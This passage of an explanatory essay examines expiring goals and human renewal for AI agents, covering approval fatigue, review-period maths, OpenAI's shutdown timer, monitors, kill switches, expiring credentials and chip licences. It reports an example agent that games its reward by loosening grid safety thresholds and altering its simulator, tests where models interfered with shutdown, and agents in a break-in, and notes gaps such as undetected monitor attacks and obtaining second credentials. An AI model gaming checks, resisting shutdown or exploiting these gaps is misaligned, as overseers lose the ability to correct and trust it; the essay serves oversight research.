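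If renewal were required, the same dependence would mean that people would hardly consider letting the goal expire. The person who decides for the hospital might see good reasons to refuse and renew anyway, because the wards couldn't work without the agent. Conitzer notes that people may be tempted to keep enjoying an AI's benefits when they should shut it down.

A hospital could find out how dependent it is on an agent by deliberately letting the agent's goal lapse for a day. If the staff can't manage that day, the renewer won't have a free choice at the next deadline, and the hospital should restore its alternatives to the agent while the agent is still working well.

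### How carefully people check

The best evidence on repeated approvals comes from coding agents, whose users may face dozens of requests in a day. Anthropic's agent Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

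Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned a more direct test, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when testers had already seen 50 or more requests. An automatic checker, which Anthropic was about to make the default for most subscribers, blocked 89% of the same commands.

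The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. And Anthropic published the figures to support a change in its own product. Even if people were three times as careful with their own projects, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

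People change how they supervise an agent over months of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work before it stops), compared with 5% for newcomers.

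Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the work by watching it and stepping in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, but people who have switched off approval requests have few other ways to intervene. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't show how often people caught a dangerous action. Experience clearly makes people approve fewer steps one by one, but it is uncertain whether they notice fewer serious problems as a result.

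People scrutinize some decisions more than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its permission requests. They probably reject many of these plans because they prefer a different approach, but the rejections still show that people don't approve everything an agent proposes. People may therefore review a renewal better if it offers a plan for the next period, with a few real choices, instead of just a "Continue?" prompt.

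Inattention also changes the best period length. If each review catches a fault with probability *p*, the fault lasts an average of *T* × (1/*p* − 1/2) hours instead of *T*/2. The table gives the best period for the same $20 review. Its two lowest catch rates come from the test of single commands, so they are only a rough guide to renewals.

| Share of faults each review catches | Best period | Cost per hour |
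|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.2 hours | $12.65 |
| 50% | 1.8 hours | $21.91 |
| 17% | 58 minutes | $41.50 |
| 5% | 30 minutes | $78.99 |

When reviews are poor, the formula shortens the renewal period, which means more reviews and is likely to make them poorer still. Even with a 3.2-hour period, a person responsible for ten agents running day and night would face about 75 renewals a day, and with a 30-minute period, about 480.

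Fewer, more thorough reviews can cost less overall. If each review cost four times as much but caught every fault, the best renewal period would be 6.3 hours and the total cost about $25 an hour, compared with $41.50 for cheap reviews that catch 17% of faults. An organisation could measure its own catch rate as the research vendor did, by occasionally slipping a report with an obvious fault into the renewer's queue. An automatic checker could also screen individual commands during the period, leaving the renewer to judge whether the work as a whole should continue.

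### Projects that last for years

Frequent stops are especially awkward for long projects. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that a user who has to keep approving requests can't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic also reports that business users who adopted the automatic checker submit about 25% more code changes, though those who chose it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

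In the period calculation, an interruption adds to the cost of each review. If the hospital loses $60 of work while its agent waits, a $20 review costs $80, and the best period doubles to 6.3 hours. Scheduling reviews at the right moment reduces this loss. The self-driving company Nuro, for example, runs research agents overnight and has finished work ready for review by morning, so nobody has to wait for the agents or get up to check on them.

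An agent can also stop early when it is unsure. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex work it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Such pauses could let the renewer set longer periods, but the renewer still needs a deadline because the agent may ask at the wrong moments and won't ask about a fault it can't detect.

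A harder objection is that the renewer may approve work that fails only years later, such as a tower that collapses after its builder's goal has ended. If the tower takes ten years to build and the goal is renewed monthly, people will review the work 120 times, and every review might find good progress.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an agent that makes its results look better while the danger grows. The agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A renewer who relied on outage counts and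 test results would see steady improvement until the grid blacked out.

The example is part of a broader argument about consequentialist objectives, which score an agent only by outcomes. Marklund and colleagues set out conditions under which a capable enough agent with a fixed consequentialist objective will cause a catastrophe, unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information. A catastrophe here means a result far worse than people would get from an agent that did nothing useful.

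The information an objective needs is at least the product of two quantities. One grows with the number of bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome. The other is 1 divided by the highest chance that any one outcome is attainable. If that chance is one in a million and a designer describes a single safe outcome, the agent almost certainly can't bring it about, so the objective has to cover something like a million alternatives. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. An extended version lets the agent generalise perfectly within a group of similar outcomes but not between groups. People's real preferences are more patterned than that, so the theorem doesn't determine how much information a real objective would need.

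The theorem also assumes that people specify the objective once, before the agent learns about its surroundings. Renewal removes that assumption. The grid's operator doesn't have to rank every possible future in advance, because she can correct the goal after seeing what the agent does with it. Marklund and colleagues add that an agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and can learn from its surroundings what people want. Both would reduce how much she has to specify at the start.

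How much this helps is an open question that the paper leaves to future work. Once people have identified a particular failure, they can usually change the objective to rule it out, but there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. Repeated updating is therefore most useful against harm that builds up slowly and visibly. It can't prevent a disaster that begins and ends within one period, because the goal is fixed until the next renewal. It also can't correct the grid agent's thresholds if nobody looks at them.

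Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do better than the harmless baseline, even when its objective contains little information. Their proof covers a limit that keeps the agent's behaviour close to that baseline. A short renewal period is a different kind of limit, but it also reduces what the agent can bring about before somebody reconsiders its goal.

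For a project that lasts years, the renewer needs evidence that the agent can't alter. The grid's operator could keep the simulator on a machine the agent can't access and, at each renewal, have an engineer compare the safety thresholds with those from before the project began. That would expose both of the agent's tricks, but the operator would have to anticipate any others herself.

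## Expiry and renewal in today's AI agents

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, contains a rule that comes close to required renewal. The version of October 27, 2025 requires every scope, an agreement between a model and its user about what the model may do on its own, to include a "shutdown timer" (OpenAI, 2025). When the timer runs out, the model must stop acting until someone confirms a new scope.

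The rule is a plain-English instruction that OpenAI trains its models to follow. It shares its name with the formal shutdown timer but involves no reward or penalty.

### What the rule requires

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI added a section with the rule "Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* connect the section with the launch of ChatGPT Agent and compare the model to a consultant working under a client's scope of work. A scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, how much money, time or access to data it may use, and when it must pause for approval. The model must stay within the scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest.

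The section has root authority, the highest of the Spec's five levels, followed by system, developer, user and guideline. No message to the model, even one from OpenAI, can override a root-level rule. A user can therefore agree to a long period but can't tell the model to ignore the timer. The Spec sets no maximum period, though, so a ten-year timer would satisfy the wording.

OpenAI suggests keeping each scope in a structured record, with fields such as the allowed tools, the maximum cost and the "latest_time". The software that runs the model could then check and enforce the terms. Because "latest_time" is a fixed time, any copy the model makes of itself would have the same deadline.

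In the Spec's main example, a user asks the model to book a business trip from San Francisco to London through a saved travel account, with a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking anything, the model proposes non-stop flights if possible, three nights in a hotel, transfers, a $4,000 budget, and a 24-hour deadline for completing all reservations. It then asks whether to go ahead.

Here the model proposes its own deadline, and the user only has to agree to it. That is convenient for a trip, but an agent that aimed to keep running could propose a longer period than the task needs and expect the user not to question it.

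If the model has booked the flights but not the hotel when the 24 hours run out, it has to stop and ask, and the traveller may have nowhere to sleep. A neighbouring section on side effects covers this problem. Before an irreversible step, the model should prepare in case someone abruptly shuts it down, for example by backing up its work, doing a trial run or recording how to reverse its actions. For the London trip, it could check that a hotel has rooms before it pays for the flights.

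In another example, a user of a coding app that is set to apply changes automatically asks for a fix to a memory leak. The product's design sets the scope, but the example gives no time limit, so the product would have to supply one.

The rule also covers sub-agents. OpenAI lists starting them among high-risk activities, alongside hacking, deception and self-modification, and prohibits it unless the model's instructions explicitly authorise it. A model that delegates work must ensure that its sub-agents, any third parties and their own sub-agents keep to the same scope and obey later changes, including orders to stop. An agent that followed this rule couldn't start a sub-agent at 5:59 to carry on after six. The rule is harder to apply to people, because the timer won't stop a human travel agent whom the model has asked to keep looking for a cheaper room.

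OpenAI also warns against making scopes too narrow. Users who must repeatedly confirm trivial actions may start confirming everything out of habit, as the approval rates for coding agents suggest. The Spec offers no method for choosing a period that avoids this.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models that take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists new guidance on oversight and revised guidance on side effects. It doesn't mention the shutdown timer, so it's unclear whether the 2025 wording has changed. The notes on two earlier updates, in December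 2025 and August 2026, don't mention a change to it either.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. One exception is that OpenAI moved the section on side effects from root level to user level. Users can now explicitly override that section, so they could waive the backups and trial runs that make a sudden stop less harmful. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus identified no functional change, given what users could already do.

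The revision also adds a section on human oversight. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) says the model should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. According to Mowshowitz, the model must also actively support attempts to shut it down, and a new note bars it from evading restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

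The 2025 version had left more room for the coffee robot's reasoning. It banned self-preservation and evading shutdown as goals in themselves, but let a model consider them when this was "strictly instrumental" to following its instructions. The coffee robot's reason for avoiding shutdown is also instrumental, because it needs to stay on only to fetch the coffee someone told it to fetch. A model could still rule out this reasoning by treating the timer, or an order to stop, as one of its instructions. A direct rule against evading shutdown depends less on the model reaching that conclusion.

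Another new passage is about human intent in general but also applies to renewal. In it, OpenAI tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Under that principle, a model that is 99% sure its user will extend the London booking must still wait for the user to extend it. Paul Christiano's preferred alternative to a genie, an agent that predicts an instruction and acts on it, would continue without waiting.

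### A rule rather than an expiring goal

The Spec's timer requires renewal, and the platform would add a cutoff if it enforced the latest time, but neither makes the model's goal expire. A model might still want the hotel booked in the 25th hour and stop only because it has learned a rule about stopping. That rule resembles the rules about actions that Carlsmith recommends for AIs with long-term goals. It has the same weakness, because the unfinished booking gives the model a reason to look for a way around it.

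Publishing the rule doesn't ensure that models learn it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says that it usually aims up to three months ahead of current model behavior. OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap. Training may lag behind the text, may accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

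The last two reasons apply to a timer. If nearly every task in training finishes well before its deadline, the model gets a lot of practice at finishing work and hardly any at leaving it undone. It could meet every deadline in training without having learned to stop when a deadline arrives and the work is unfinished.

Even a model that has learned the rule needs the current time to follow it. A language model has no clock of its own, so it must get the time from the platform or run a command to check it. If it starts a two-hour computation ten minutes before the deadline, it may not detect that the period has ended until the result comes back. The platform could prevent this by refusing commands that would run past the deadline, or by interrupting them.

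### Missing tests

OpenAI has published tests of how well its models follow the Spec in general. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Spec, an average of fewer than three per point. Each prompt is a short conversation with a note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median is 6 or 7.

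| Model | Share of responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

These figures provide very little evidence about the timer. The prompts cover only text exchanges in simple, everyday situations, and OpenAI measures behaviour in agentic settings internally. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. They report no separate result for stopping when a scope expires.

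In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan examined the system card, the document published with a new model, for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding agent that OpenAI released in February 2026. The card covers isolating the agent and avoiding data destruction, but it doesn't clearly evaluate whether the agent keeps to an agreed scope, for instance by pausing for approval when it should. Chan proposes that developers publish an evaluation result for every behaviour in their specs or explain why they have none.

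The closest public evidence comes from Palisade Research, whose tests since 2025 have found that some models interfere with attempts to shut them down before they finish a task.

A test of whether an agent stops when its time runs out would be fairly easy to grade. Chan points out that it is simpler to check whether a model ever produces certain content than whether it balances two principles well. Checking whether an agent stopped at a stated time is also simple. Testers could give an agent a six-hour job and a three-hour scope, with nobody available to confirm another. They could vary how close the job was to completion at the deadline, and check whether any sub-agents stopped as well. They would first have to switch off the platform's own enforcement so that the test measured the agent's behavior rather than the platform's.

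### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The constitution has no shutdown timer. Anthropic relies on Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down. Chan notes that Anthropic also relies on Claude to avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions.

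Anthropic's guidance leans towards Claude carrying on with long tasks, because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. It encourages Claude to find ways to ask questions or keep its choices reversible while it works. But if Claude notices that no human seems to know a process is still running, it may bring the work to an orderly close or seek someone's attention before continuing. The work therefore lapses only if Claude notices this and decides to stop, whereas under OpenAI's rule the period ends whether or not the model thinks anything is wrong.

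When Chan compared the companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a comparable document. Google DeepMind's earlier chatbot, Sparrow, had a list of rules that might qualify, but Chan couldn't tell whether they still applied to Google's models. Companies may also have unpublished rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to submit their model specs to the EU's AI Office, and doesn't limit this to published specs.

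OpenAI's published rule is the only one of the three that sets a default time limit. Anthropic's approach depends more on the model's judgement and on people asking it to stop.

### How long agents run

A coding agent usually stops long before an expiry timer would matter. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, after which the agent waited for a person. The user's next message serves as a kind of renewal. But by January 2026, about one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, nearly double the equivalent duration in October 2025.

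These numbers come from a single product and are almost a year old. They also leave out most of the longest work, which people increasingly hand to agents that run in the background, such as those Nuro runs overnight. OpenAI's agents must have been active for even longer in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

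With a one-hour timer, most coding sessions would end before the deadline, but an overnight job would need eight or more renewals. The rule therefore most affects agents whose users are least likely to be at their desks, and those users have a strong reason to ask for longer periods.

Commercial pressure also favors letting agents work without interruption. In November 2025, OpenAI's coding tool Codex began offering users a smaller model when they reached 90% of their five-hour usage limit, so that they could "work longer without interruptions". A usage limit stops an agent to ration computing power, and the user can continue without reviewing anything once the limit resets.

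### Stopping an agent from outside

Since the break-in, OpenAI has built a safeguard that partly reverses the usual default. According to Axios, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In effect, the agent's permission to continue expires half an hour after an alarm unless a human renews it. Staff still have to do the pausing, but OpenAI says it aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

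The half hour begins only if the monitor detects something, whereas a required renewal doesn't depend on an alarm. Anthropic tested its own monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running ten trials of each. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitor caught only eight every time. METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found further weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

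Other controls restrict what an agent needs to work. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a company's whole account. The product then blocks the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that the agent needs to access other services. According to the company, the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Like a stop button, the product takes effect only when an operator uses it.

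A credential that expires stops working without anyone having to revoke it. GitHub, which hosts software projects, issues tokens to outside apps that expire after one hour. GitHub then refuses the token, and turning back the clock on the agent's computer won't help, because GitHub checks the time on its own servers. For the London trip, the travel company could issue a token that allowed up to $4,000 in bookings and expired after 24 hours. If the model forgot its scope and tried to book something in the 25th hour, the booking would fail.

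Most expiring credentials don't require a human to renew them. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, a program can hold a second, longer-lived token and exchange it for a new short-lived one whenever the old one runs out. The short lifetime limits the damage if someone steals the token, and the exchange is automatic so that it doesn't interrupt the user. An agent could run this way for months on one-hour tokens. To make human renewal mandatory, the service would have to require a person's approval before each exchange, or at least at the end of each renewal period, and store that approval where the agent can't forge it.

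An expired credential also ends only the access it granted. The agent is still running, it keeps whatever it has already copied, and an order it has scheduled for next week will still go through. If its goal continues past the deadline, it has a reason to obtain a second credential while the first still works, much as the coffee robot had a reason to look for a battery.

A control on the chips would reach further. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid "operating license". Without a licence, the chip would stop, as would any agent running on it and any copies or sub-agents on the same hardware. If each licence expired after a fixed time, failing to renew it would stop the chip.

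The licence would be poorly suited to supervising an individual agent. One chip may serve many customers, and a large AI system runs across many chips, so refusing a licence because of one faulty agent could also stop a hospital's record transfer. The body issuing licences would probably know who owned a chip but very little about the work running on it. It could decide whether a company should keep its computing power, but it would struggle to judge whether a particular task should continue.

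In September 2026, Axios still described the licence as a proposal. Versions of the technology exist, but according to the think tank, they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into every such chip. Even then, older chips without it would still work, and an agent that could move to one wouldn't need a licence.
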